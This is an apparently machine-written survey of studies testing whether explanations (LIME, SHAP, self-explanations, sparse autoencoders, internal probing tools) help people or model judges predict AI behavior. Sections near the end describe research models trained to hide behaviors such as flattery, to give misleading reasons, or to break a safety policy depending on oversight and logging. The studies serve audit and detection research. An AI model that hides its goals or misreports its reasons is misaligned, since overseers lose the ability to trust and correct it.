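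Twenty tests of methods that do nothing would produce one significant result on average. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. This raises LIME's p-value to 0.28 and the prototypes' to 0.64, so neither remains significant. Bonferroni is too strict for overlapping tests, but the more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries, also finds no significant results. Even if the five methods on tables were the only tests, LIME's corrected p-value would be 0.07. The two results justify a larger study, but they don't establish that either method works.

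The intervals are also wide. LIME's gain on tables could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 points, and the prototypes' gain in counterfactual simulation anywhere from 1 to 18. The study had only 39 completed or partial tests across ten combinations of method and data, or about four people per combination. Resampling so few people tends to understate how much people differ, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The before-and-after design also makes practice effects possible.

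The average gain across the methods may be more informative than the two significant results. Weighted by the number of responses, it was about 6 points in counterfactual simulation and zero in forward simulation. People could see the explanation while they answered in the counterfactual task, but had to rely on memory in forward simulation. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people see them next to the input. Given the averages, this could be true of the other methods as well.

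### Why might LIME work better on tables?

LIME may work better on tables than on text, but this isn't certain. Its gain is about 10 points larger on tables, with a rough 95 percent interval of −3 to 23 points.

Hase and Bansal offer no specific explanation for the gap. They write that a method may succeed in one domain and fail in another. From the failed movie-review example, they conclude that explanations must use features suited to the problem and show which parts of an example matter for a new one.

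One conjecture is that lessons from a table are easier to reuse than lessons from text. The income data has 12 attributes, such as age and marital status, and every person has a value for each. Sixteen LIME explanations with five weights each contain 80 weights, so each attribute appears in about seven explanations on average. People can learn that marriage usually raises the model's estimate and apply this to the next person. With 16 movie reviews, the 80 weights are on words, and few of those words may appear in the next review.

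Another possibility is that LIME's word weights measure the wrong kind of change. LIME estimates the effect of removing a word, but the counterfactual test replaced words with others. The weight of "human" doesn't show how the model will react to "devoid". Hase and Bansal also note that their altered reviews often contained wording no real reviewer would use, which may have made the model's behavior harder to predict.

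Results from one income table are weak evidence about tables in general, because differences between tables may affect how well explanations work. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), 127 volunteers predicted the decisions of a simple AI system. They understood explanations about categories more readily than explanations about continuous numbers. They predicted more accurately with counterfactual explanations than with none, but no more accurately than with causal ones. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) tested LIME and two other methods on 32 tables, using software measures and no human participants. The quality of the explanations seemed to depend mainly on the complexity of the dataset and the distribution of its features.

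### One word list for a whole model

A single list of influential words might help people more than a new explanation for every text if they need lessons that carry over from one text to the next. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* tested this with BERT, a neural language model trained to separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The model was right 89.8 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for people.

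The researchers trained a linear surrogate, or "student", to explain the whole model. They recorded BERT's output for 13,700 hotel reviews and fitted a single set of word weights to predict those outputs. The student's predictions matched BERT's on 88.2 percent of these reviews. LIME also fits a linear model, but it fits a new one around each review.

The study had 173 participants, with about 25 in each group. During training, some saw words highlighted by LIME, integrated gradients or the student's weights. Another group saw the student's highlights and a list of the 20 strongest words for each class. Participants then received new reviews without explanations. For each one, they guessed BERT's output and edited the review to lower BERT's confidence without changing what it said about the stay. Everyone could see the confidence change as they edited.

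| Explanation during training | Predicted BERT's output | Flipped the output by editing | Average fall in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Student's weights | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| Student's weights and word list | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

The prediction column combines guesses from training and testing, because people always guessed before they saw an explanation. No method significantly improved these guesses. But in editing, people with the word list flipped BERT's output 2.5 times as often as people without explanations. The regression estimate of this advantage is 18.7 points (95 percent interval, 10.8 to 26.6).

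The student's highlights without the list were 7.3 points ahead of no explanation, but the interval for that difference includes zero. They still did much better than LIME's highlights, although both appeared in the same format. People readily followed LIME's highlights, and 67 percent of their first word substitutions changed a word in the top fifth of LIME's ranking. But editing those words lowered BERT's confidence less than editing the words the student highlighted, so LIME's highlights seem to have directed people's attention to less useful words.

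The list could help people edit reviews without helping them predict the model's output, because it shows some words that affect that output but not how the model combines all the words in a review. About one edit in five used a word from the list, even after it had disappeared from the screen. The benefit was smaller for a model that was itself linear. When people had studied the true weights of a logistic regression classifier, their edits lowered its confidence by 8.9 points, compared with 5.9 without the weights. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* describes this difference as significant in the text, but its table of regression results gives an interval that includes zero.

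### Single changes and similar cases in tables

For tables, an even simpler alternative is to change one value and rerun the model. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, compared this method, called Occlusion-1, with SHAP. They explained QCancer, a program that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. Occlusion-1 sets one feature to the value of a healthy baseline patient and records how far the risk falls:

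contribution = f(x) − f(x with that feature at its baseline value)

One fictitious patient, a 65-year-old heavy smoker who had trouble swallowing, had an estimated risk of 31.9 percent. It would fall by 30.8 points without the trouble swallowing and by 28.7 without her age. The six contributions in her explanation add up to 108 points, far more than the total risk, because her risk factors strengthen each other. SHAP avoids this double counting by averaging each feature's effect over many combinations of the others. QCancer's 15 features have 32,768 possible combinations.

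Members of the public and medical students felt they understood Occlusion-1 better than SHAP, and they trusted it more. But only the written version of Occlusion-1 clearly beat the SHAP charts; the chart version did not. Since there was no written version of SHAP, the preference may have come from the text rather than the simpler calculation. The preference also reflects how well people felt they understood an explanation, so it doesn't show whether they could predict QCancer's output.

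A person can also judge a row of a table by looking at similar rows, as real estate appraisers do when they value a house. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Comparables XAI*, tested whether adding calculations to similar cases improves on the cases alone. Their 330 participants estimated house prices or salaries with one of four displays:

- similar cases and an average weighted by similarity
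- the same cases with a linear regression fitted across them
- cases with linear adjustments, which use LIME to estimate how each difference changes the value
- cases with trace adjustments, which follow the model's predictions step by step from the similar case to the new one

Linear adjustments add the same amount for each additional square foot. Suppose a model adds $100,000 for the first 1,000 extra square feet and $20,000 for the next 1,000. A straight line based on the first 1,000 would add $200,000 for all 2,000, while a trace would add $120,000.

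In one example from the study, two similar houses had sold for $600,000 and $710,000. The trace adjusted these prices to about $571,000 and $662,000 to account for size, condition and distance from downtown. Averaging the adjusted prices, weighted by similarity, gave an estimate of $620,000. Without the adjustments, the estimate would have been about $659,000.

Each participant saw between one and four similar cases per question and gave a range that they were 90 percent sure contained the true value. The researchers used the midpoint as the estimate. Estimates were more accurate with trace adjustments than with the other displays (p < 0.0001), and the ranges were narrower (p = 0.0008). Linear regression and LIME-based adjustments had no detectable advantage over plain similar cases. Zhang and colleagues plot the average errors but don't give the figures, so it is hard to say how much the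 trace adjustments helped.

The study measured joint performance, since participants estimated the true price or salary with the model's prediction already on the screen. The display also showed its own estimate, which in software tests was closest to the true value when the display used trace adjustments. People could do well by copying that number, and one participant in an earlier interview study described doing roughly this with linear adjustments. To show that the trace improves understanding of the model, researchers would have to hide the model's prediction and ask people to estimate it instead of the true value.

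## Language models' explanations of themselves

Language models' explanations of their own answers, or self-explanations, come in two common kinds. In a chain of thought, the model writes its reasoning step by step before it answers. In a post-hoc explanation, it answers first and then gives reasons. The baseline for both is showing people only the answer.

One way to test self-explanations is counterfactual simulation, in which people predict the model's answer to a related question. In one item from Hong and Roth's experiment, the model was asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and it answered no. The follow-up question was whether they could if they were modified to match the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. The first answer alone gives people little basis for predicting the second. The model's explanation mentioned differences in shape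 and weight, which the modification removes, but also the risk of damaging the Oscars, which remains, so even a detailed explanation can leave the next answer unclear.

In an early version of this test, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) measured how often people correctly guessed a model's answers after seeing its explanation, but had no baseline for how often they would have done so without it. The explanations often misled people about the model, and the more plausible ones were no more useful for predicting its answers.

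### What 28 people predicted

In January 2026, Hong and Roth compared people's predictions with and without explanations. Their 28 volunteers were university students, most of whom used language models frequently. The researchers chose 50 yes/no questions that GPT-4 had answered and explained, and changed each one in seven ways to make follow-up questions. Language models wrote three of the seven freely, and the other four each made a specific kind of change.

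| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Reverses an assumption | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Replaces a key term | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Swaps a word such as "all" for "some" | 82% | 84% | +2 |
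| All | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2.0 |

Each type of change covers 100 questions, so the overall gain is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. If different people had answered in each round, chance could easily have produced a difference of 5 points in either direction. The same people answered in both rounds, which makes the comparison more precise, but the differences between the rows are still too small to show which kinds of question benefit from an explanation.

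People's confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, much more than their accuracy did. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites other studies in which people found self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong.

Participants also wrote down how they made each prediction. Explanations helped most when they contained a criterion that people could apply to the follow-up question. They helped less when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation did not cover. One participant read that a purchase was possible "if all conditions align" and could not tell whether the model's answer would stay the same after the conditions changed. Some explanations misled people. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly concluded that the model would call police officers' work dangerous.

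All participants answered the same questions first without explanations and then with them, and no group answered twice without explanations. Practice alone could therefore account for the 2-point gain, or fatigue could have hidden a larger gain.

The study also had no sham explanation for comparison, such as a paragraph that restates the answer at length, so the rise in confidence may come from having more text to read. The instructions probably added to the rise, since they told participants to use the explanation in the second round and encouraged them to quote from it.

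### Larger gains for software judges

Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models. The weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, gained about 30 percentage points from chains of thought and 32 from post-hoc explanations. The stronger one, GPT-4.1, gained 15 and 16. The researchers attribute the difference to the fact that GPT-4.1 already predicted better without explanations, which left less room for improvement.

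These gains are not comparable with the 2 points for people, because the judges could answer that they couldn't guess, which counted as an error, while people had to choose yes or no. Much of the judges' gain came from giving that answer less often.

When GPT-4 had written both the chain of thought and the follow-up question, the weaker judge guessed on 57 percent of the questions when it saw no explanations and 91 percent when it saw them. Its accuracy on the questions where it guessed rose only from 84 to 88 percent, but its overall score, which gives no credit for skipped questions, rose 33 points, from 48 to 81 percent. If it had guessed on every question and been right on half of those it had skipped, its score would have risen 16 points, from 69 to 85 percent. The same adjustment reduces the stronger judge's gain from 15 points to 7. People gained 1 point on follow-up questions written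 by GPT-4.

The judges' predictions also often differed from people's. On questions both answered, the weaker judge agreed with people about 60 percent of the time and the stronger one about 57 percent, with or without explanations. Random guessing would produce 50 percent agreement. A language model's gain from an explanation is therefore a poor estimate of how much the explanation would help a person.

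### Eighteen models and five predictors

In February 2026, Mayne and colleagues published a much larger experiment that used language models, rather than people, as predictors. They tested the self-explanations of 18 models on seven datasets covering topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. For example, a model would judge whether a patient had heart disease and explain its answer. Another model then had to predict the first model's answer for a similar patient.

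Self-explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 points. In normalized terms, they removed between 11 and 37 percent of the errors that the predictors made without them. The size of the gain depended heavily on the predictor:

| Predictor | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Wrongly predicted a change, without explanation | Wrongly predicted a change, with explanation |
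|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 38.8% | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 35.4% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 29.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 17.2% | 11.8% |

The two strongest predictors gained about 5 points and the other three about 11 or 12. The last two columns cover the cases in which the model's answer stayed the same. Without explanations, the predictors often wrongly expected a small change in the patient's details to alter the answer. The explanations made this mistake less common.

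Mayne and colleagues see this correction as a real benefit of the explanations. But people may not make the same mistake. Many participants in Hong and Roth's experiment made the opposite one and assumed that a similar question would get the same answer. An explanation that mainly stops software from expecting too many changes might not help them.

### Explanations from other models

A self-explanation could also help the predictor by supplying general knowledge, such as which symptoms suggest heart disease, without revealing anything specific to the model that wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. This is a stricter baseline than the answer alone, because the predictor still gets a sensible explanation.

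| Models being predicted | Normalized gain, own explanation | Normalized gain, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.342 | 0.312 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.350 | 0.332 |
| GPT-5 | 0.359 | 0.317 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.302 | 0.280 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.329 | 0.302 |

Another model's explanation provided 88 to 95 percent of the benefit of a self-explanation. The remaining advantage of self-explanations was statistically reliable but small. Without an explanation, the predictors made about 28 errors per 100 predictions, so an advantage of 0.017 to 0.043 means roughly one more correct prediction per 100.

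In one case where the model's own explanation did matter, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon quit. GPT-5.2 emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned low pay, an entry-level job, age and education. The models disagreed about a similar employee with more education and more years at the company. All five predictors were right when given the model's own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

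Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they make decisions. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt this, arguing that a language model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no access to information about that process. The small advantage does not settle the dispute, because the same learned associations shape a model's answers and its explanations. Its explanations could therefore fit its own answers slightly better even if it can't observe its own computation.

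In a second alternative baseline, the predictor saw only the changed question, not the model's answer to the original one. Adding the original answer and an explanation improved predictions here too, but this baseline is easier to beat because it gives the predictor less information. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had the largest gain, partly because it almost always chose the same answer. A predictor could use the original answer to guess the new one without reading an explanation.

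### Misleading explanations and a negative result

Some explanations also mislead even when explanations help on average. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men, which contradicted that principle.

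For the models whose rates Mayne and colleagues report, all five predictors were wrong in 6 to 15 percent of cases even though they had the explanation. The researchers call these explanations highly misleading, but some may only have been unhelpful, since the definition does not require the predictors to have been right without the explanation. On the moral dilemmas, however, the explanations of several small models clearly lowered the predictors' accuracy, with a normalized gain of −0.30 for Gemma 3 12B.

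*Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) found that two Qwen models' explanations of themselves did not, on average, improve predictions of their behavior. The predictors were again language models, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. They saw a transcript of a model's behavior, with or without the model's explanation, and predicted how changes to the input would affect that behavior.

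The researchers then trained the two models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. *Would this change your answer?* suggests that the contrast with Mayne and colleagues' results may come from differences between the tasks. Patients and employees described by a few attributes are probably easier cases, since an explanation can name the attributes that matter.

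### Simulators that bypass the explanation

A test with simulated participants can also underestimate an explanation if the participants ignore it. In September 2026, Poché and colleagues examined this problem using four language models as the participants. The models received a text classifier's outputs, with or without explanations, then predicted the classifier's outputs on new texts. The explanations were concepts, word weights or written reasons.

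Three of the four simulators did slightly better with explanations, but most of their predictions stayed the same. Poché and colleagues suspect that the simulators mainly classified the texts themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output. On IMDB movie reviews, the simulators' predictions matched the true sentiment nearly 100 percent of the time, whatever information they had. The classifier was wrong on half of the test items, so this strategy predicts the classifier's output correctly only half the time.

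Clearly different explanations could produce the same score. For a classifier that sorted short biographies by profession, a good concept method described "dentist" with terms such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another method associated the word "Professor" with evidence against "dentist". Simulators averaged 71.2 percent with either method on the biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. Explicitly telling them to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

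The largest gains came on a task in which the classifier had to distinguish similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance. This fits the suspicion that the simulators ignored explanations on the other tasks, because a simulator is probably more likely to use an explanation when it can't easily classify the text itself. But the explanations for the other tasks may instead have contained little useful information. Poché and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the simulators ignored the explanations, and they tested only simulators with at most 15 billion parameters. Larger models might follow them more closely.

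To make such tests more reliable, they recommend using several simulators and reporting each one's results separately, adding more of the classifier's errors to the test items, and choosing tasks that a simulator can't solve from prior knowledge. To show that a simulator responds to explanations as people do, researchers would still need to give both the same items under the same rules and compare how much the explanations help each.

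### Plain templates and fluent rewrites

A feature attribution can also be written as a sentence, so it can be compared directly with a self-explanation. In June 2026, Hong and Roth made this comparison in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, using software judges and no human participants. They asked three small language models 1,204 questions about Wikipedia passages. For each question, a judge had to predict the model's answer to another question about the same passage.

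An attribution program altered parts of the passage and measured how the probability of the model's answer changed, to find what the model had relied on. The simplest explanation was a fixed template beginning "The model mainly relies on", filled in with the most influential sentence. Other templates named the most influential word, or both the sentence and the word. A language model also turned the selected evidence into a more fluent explanation.

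The table shows how much each explanation improved two judges' predictions of Llama 3's answers. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the model's answer exactly, apart from minor formatting differences.

| Explanation | Gain for GPT-5 mini (points) | Gain for DeepSeek-R1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 17.9 |
| Template with the influential sentence | 16.9 | 3.9 |
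| Template with the sentence and a word | 8.9 | 3.9 |
| Template with a random sentence | 4.5 | not tested |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Fluent rewrite | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Template with the influential word | −0.3 | −0.1 |

With GPT-5 mini as the judge, the methods ranked in the same order for all three models. The plain sentence template did much better than the fluent rewrite. The random sentence served as a control, and GPT-5 mini gained 12 points more from the influential sentence than from the random one, so the choice of sentence mattered.

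That does not mean the judge learned how the model reasons. The prompts printed in the paper contain the questions and the model's first answer but not the passage, so a sentence quoted from the passage gave the judge facts it could not otherwise see. The influential sentence may also be more likely than a random one to contain the answer to the second question, since some of the questions are deliberately similar.

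The rewrites may have helped so little because they left out details that the template kept. In one example, the model had answered that Arthur Woolf patented an engine in 1805. The template quoted the whole sentence from the passage, which also mentioned an invention from 1804, while the rewrite mentioned only the patent. A judge asked about 1804 would find the answer in the template but not in the rewrite.

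Missing facts do not explain the whole pattern, because adding the most influential word to the template removed no information yet nearly halved GPT-5 mini's gain. GPT-5 mini's judgments apparently depended on the wording as well as the content. DeepSeek-R1 gained only 3.9 points from each version, less than GPT-5 mini gained from random sentences. DeepSeek-R1 was not tested with random sentences, so it is uncertain whether either version would help it more than they would.

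Chains of thought can give away answers too. In an example that Hong and Roth present as a success, the second question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model's chain of thought already included the statement that the passage does not mention such an office, so the judge could correctly predict that the model would give no answer. Chains of thought from the other two models were nearly as useful as a model's own. For Llama 3, they produced gains of 19.0 and 22.8 points, compared with 24.0 for its own. As in the experiment by Mayne and colleagues, most of the benefit was not specific to the model.

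The two studies have conflicting results on chains of thought. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen 3 models' final explanations helped predictors more than their chains of thought did. The chains averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the useful information may have been harder to find in the chains. In the Wikipedia experiment, the chains of thought averaged about 33 words. The conflict may therefore be due more to length and task than to whether the model gave its reasons before or after answering.

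*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had already suggested that counterfactual simulation may suit skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones. The Wikipedia questions clearly show this difficulty, because a judge can benefit from a fact in an explanation without learning anything about the model. A person checking the model's answers would usually have the passage and could look up such facts without an explanation.

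## Tools that read a network's internals against plain questioning

A language model's account of itself may leave out or misstate what drives its answers. Some tools read the activations inside the network instead. The baseline is to question the model and watch how it responds, which requires no access to its internals. Most tests comparing the two approaches use software in place of people, and the few human studies mainly concern single units in a network.

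### Written descriptions of units

A program can write a short description of what a unit responds to, such as "dogs", instead of showing people images that activate it. Simple methods choose from a list of candidate concepts. For example, CLIP-Dissect uses a network trained on images and text to estimate how well each concept fits each picture, then picks the concept whose scores best match the unit's activations. Other methods use large language models. Describe-and-Dissect generates a description from the images that activate the unit most, and MAIA is an agent that can also create or edit images to test possible descriptions.

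Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, compared five such methods. Earlier crowd studies had asked people whether a description fit the images that excite a unit most. A description can pass that test and still be too narrow or too broad for the rest of the dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore measured the correlation between the unit's activation a and the presence of the concept c (1 or 0) across all pictures:

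ρ = average of (a − mean of a)(c − mean of c) / (spread of a × spread of c)

Suppose a unit's activations for four pictures are 8, 6, 1 and 1. Only the first two show dogs, and only the first dog is a poodle. Both "dog" and "poodle" fit the top picture, but the correlation with the activations is 0.97 for "dog" and 0.75 for "poodle".

Paying three workers to label every picture would have cost about $600 per description. The researchers instead selected 90 pictures for each description, favoring those that activate the unit and probably show the concept, and corrected the estimate for this selection. Two workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk marked which pictures contained the concept, and a formula combined their labels, allowing for an error rate of about 13 percent. This reduced the cost to $0.72 per description, so the researchers could test 1,000 pairs of units and descriptions.

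| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations (one concept) | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.123 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.077 |
| Describe-and-Dissect (language model) | 0.158 | 0.067 |
| MAIA (language model) | 0.122 | 0.094 |

Linear Explanations, which fits a concept to the unit's whole range of activations, scored highest on both networks. On average across the two, it led each language-model method by more than three standard errors. The other simple methods did not consistently beat the language-model methods, since one of those, Describe-and-Dissect, came second on the ResNet-50. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that the language-model methods produce overly specific descriptions because they focus on the images that activate a unit most.

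Even the best descriptions account for only about 3 percent of the variation in activation, partly because workers made mistakes and a yes-or-no concept cannot match a graded activation. The study tests whether descriptions are correct, not whether they help people, because workers marked what the pictures showed and never had to predict a unit's activation. No group used natural exemplars, the baseline that did well against synthetic images.

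### Sparse autoencoders

A unit that responds to several unrelated things is hard to describe in a few words. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that converts a layer's activations into a longer list of numbers, most of them usually zero, from which it can approximately rebuild the original activations. Each number acts as a new unit, which researchers hope responds to only one thing.

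*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) tested whether people could predict the activations of two SAE units. For each unit, participants saw five bird photographs, each divided into 16 patches labeled with low, medium or high activation. They wrote what the unit seemed to respond to, then rated the patches of ten new photographs.

The average correlation between people's ratings and the true activations was 0.51 for a unit that responds to branches and 0.63 for one that responds to water. Gemma, a language model that read captions of the patches, reached 0.66 and 0.88. The human averages are probably too high for people in general, because the researchers dropped 5 of the 21 participants, whose explanations of both units were missing or very vague.

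People clearly learned something about these two units, but no group rated patches for the network's ordinary units as a baseline, so the results don't show that the SAE made the network easier to understand. Chiaburu and colleagues compared SAE units with ordinary ones only by using software. In the final layer of one network, Gemma predicted SAE units better, with an average correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.28 for ordinary units. But ordinary units scored slightly better on another software measure, the similarity of the images that excite a unit.

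Results for language models are hard to combine as well. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and found that differences in design and evaluation make it harder to judge how effective sparse autoencoders are.

### People with and without internal tools

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) is the closest comparison for language models that used human participants. Participants wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot, using either a plain interface or one that also displayed scores for traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. As in the concept methods for images, each trait corresponds to a direction in activation space, which the researchers found by comparing instructions that elicit the trait with instructions that elicit its opposite. The display scores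 a participant's instructions against that direction.

The display significantly increased people's trust in the chatbot but did not change how they revised their instructions. People also misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyze. However, the researchers compared those judgments with the model's internal activations, so a person could disagree with the trait score and still correctly predict how the chatbot would behave.

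Other studies examined how people use tools that read a model's internals. In an early study for *PatchLens* (2026), newcomers at a summer school tried the logit lens, which converts activations in a middle layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. Nine of the ten who completed the exercise found signs of potentially interesting behavior, but participants struggled to judge what the results meant. Several wanted to change the activations to see whether the model's behavior changed. Twelve students tried *ConceptViz* (2025), a program for exploring SAE units, in a study of its components and usability.

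A literature search in December 2026 found no experiment in which human auditors investigated a model with and without tools that read its internals, although one may exist. The remaining evidence comes from software auditors and predictors, and those results may not carry over to people.

### When questioning would have been enough

Suppose an auditor questions a model, studies its SAE units and discovers that it favors a certain brand of car. This doesn't show that the SAE units helped, because asking the model for its reasons might have been enough to reveal the preference. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder.

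To control for it, they trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten fields of information. Each model learned a different hidden rule that used between one and four of the fields. For example, a model might decide whether to break a safety policy based on the level of oversight, whether logging is on, and the estimated risk. The researchers trained the models in three ways:

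- **Faithful explanations:** the model learned to give reasons that match its rule.
- **No explanations:** the model learned only to answer yes or no.
- **Misleading explanations:** the model learned to cite a different rule based on fields that its real rule ignores.

The software predictor consisted of two language models. GPT-5.1 saw ten inputs with the studied model's answers and wrote a rule, and GPT-4.1 used that rule to predict the model's answers to 90 new inputs. Every method used the same ten inputs and answers. In the questioning condition, the researchers started the studied model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let it finish the sentence. In each of the other conditions, GPT-5.1 received the output of one tool that reads the model's internals.

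| Added to the ten answers | No explanations | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE units | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model's explanations were faithful, asking it for its reasons did at least as well as every internal tool. When its explanations were absent or misleading, the plain gradient and relevance patching, two related feature attribution methods, were the most useful. SAE units, the logit lens and circuit tracing, which follows connections between internal features, made little difference.

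A simpler method came close to relevance patching, the best internal tool. A program searched for decision rules that fit the ten answers and had those rules vote on each new input. It scored 77.1 percent when there were no explanations and 78.5 percent when the explanations were misleading, within 3 points of relevance patching in both cases. The program had an advantage because the researchers gave it the form of the rules, but its scores show that a better analysis of the model's answers can recover much of what an internal tool adds.

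Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any tool can add. Let D be the model's answers so far, V its stated reasons, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. For the best possible predictor:

gain in accuracy from W ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

I measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already knows D, V and X. If the stated reasons reveal the whole rule, I is 0 and the tool cannot help. If I is 0.02 (in natural-logarithm units), the gain is at most √(0.02/2) = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. Real predictors may gain less or do worse, because they can misread the tool's output.

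Relevance patching was better at revealing which fields mattered than how the model used them. It raised the predictor's score for identifying the relevant fields from 61.6 without explanations to 78.4. The predictor still had to work out details such as the level at which a risk estimate changes the answer. That may be why all methods did poorly on rules with four fields, with accuracies of about 57 to 61 percent.

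The other internal tools seem to have measured the wrong thing. In one of the decision tasks, relevance patching scores depended mostly on whether the rule used a field, while logit lens scores depended far more on which field it was, whether or not the rule used it. A tool can therefore correctly show that a model has registered a car's color without showing whether color affects its decision.

The rules and models in *Pando* are much simpler than those an auditor would face in practice. The predictor also could not choose its own questions. A good questioner might learn more from ten inputs that change one field at a time than from ten random ones.

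### Hidden behaviors and better questions

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviors, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and to avoid admitting them. A software auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, chose its own questions as it investigated each model, and made ten guesses about the model's hidden behavior. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

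With ordinary chat, the auditor succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. Adding a second language model that wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text raised success the most, to 58.0 percent. Two other ways of organizing the questioning raised it to between 51 and 54 percent, and all three did better than every internal tool. Giving the auditor the same ways of prompting without a second model to write the prompts made almost no difference.

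The five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average when researchers had planted the behavior through documents describing it and had trained the model less thoroughly against confessing. They made little difference for models trained on example conversations. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little with any type of model. Changing the activations to make the model more honest reduced the overall success rate to 22.3 percent.

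Unlike *Pando*, this comparison did not give every method the same number of answers. Sheshadri and colleagues limited how much the auditor could write but did not count the tools' output toward that limit, so the best questioning methods may have won partly because they produced more answers. That matters less to an auditor who can easily ask a model thousands of questions.

The results also depend on the auditor's skill. Some tools revealed useful evidence in separate tests, but the auditor used them too little, could not tell the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a correct guess. A human expert might make better use of the same evidence, which is one reason to test people directly.

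The benefit of internal tools can depend on which bias was planted. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), a software auditor looked for biases in models trained on clinical tasks. All three internal tools improved its results for racial bias, but steering, which changes the activations, made them worse for age bias. Plain questioning worked better on models the more often they mentioned their bias (correlation 0.79). The elicitation confounder would produce this pattern.

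### Behavior that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* tested tools that read a network's internals on behavior that no one had deliberately planted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B read a script containing the function randomNum(max, min) and stated that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

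As in the paper's test of self-explanations, a software predictor judged how likely a proposed edit to the prompt was to change the behavior, this time with or without one of three tools. The first, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The second, a natural-language autoencoder, describes activations in free text. The third lists the most active SAE units with short descriptions.

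The table shows how well three predictors separated edits that mattered from those that did not. Each number is the probability that the predictor ranked a randomly chosen edit that mattered above a randomly chosen one that did not, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
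| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With SAE units | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

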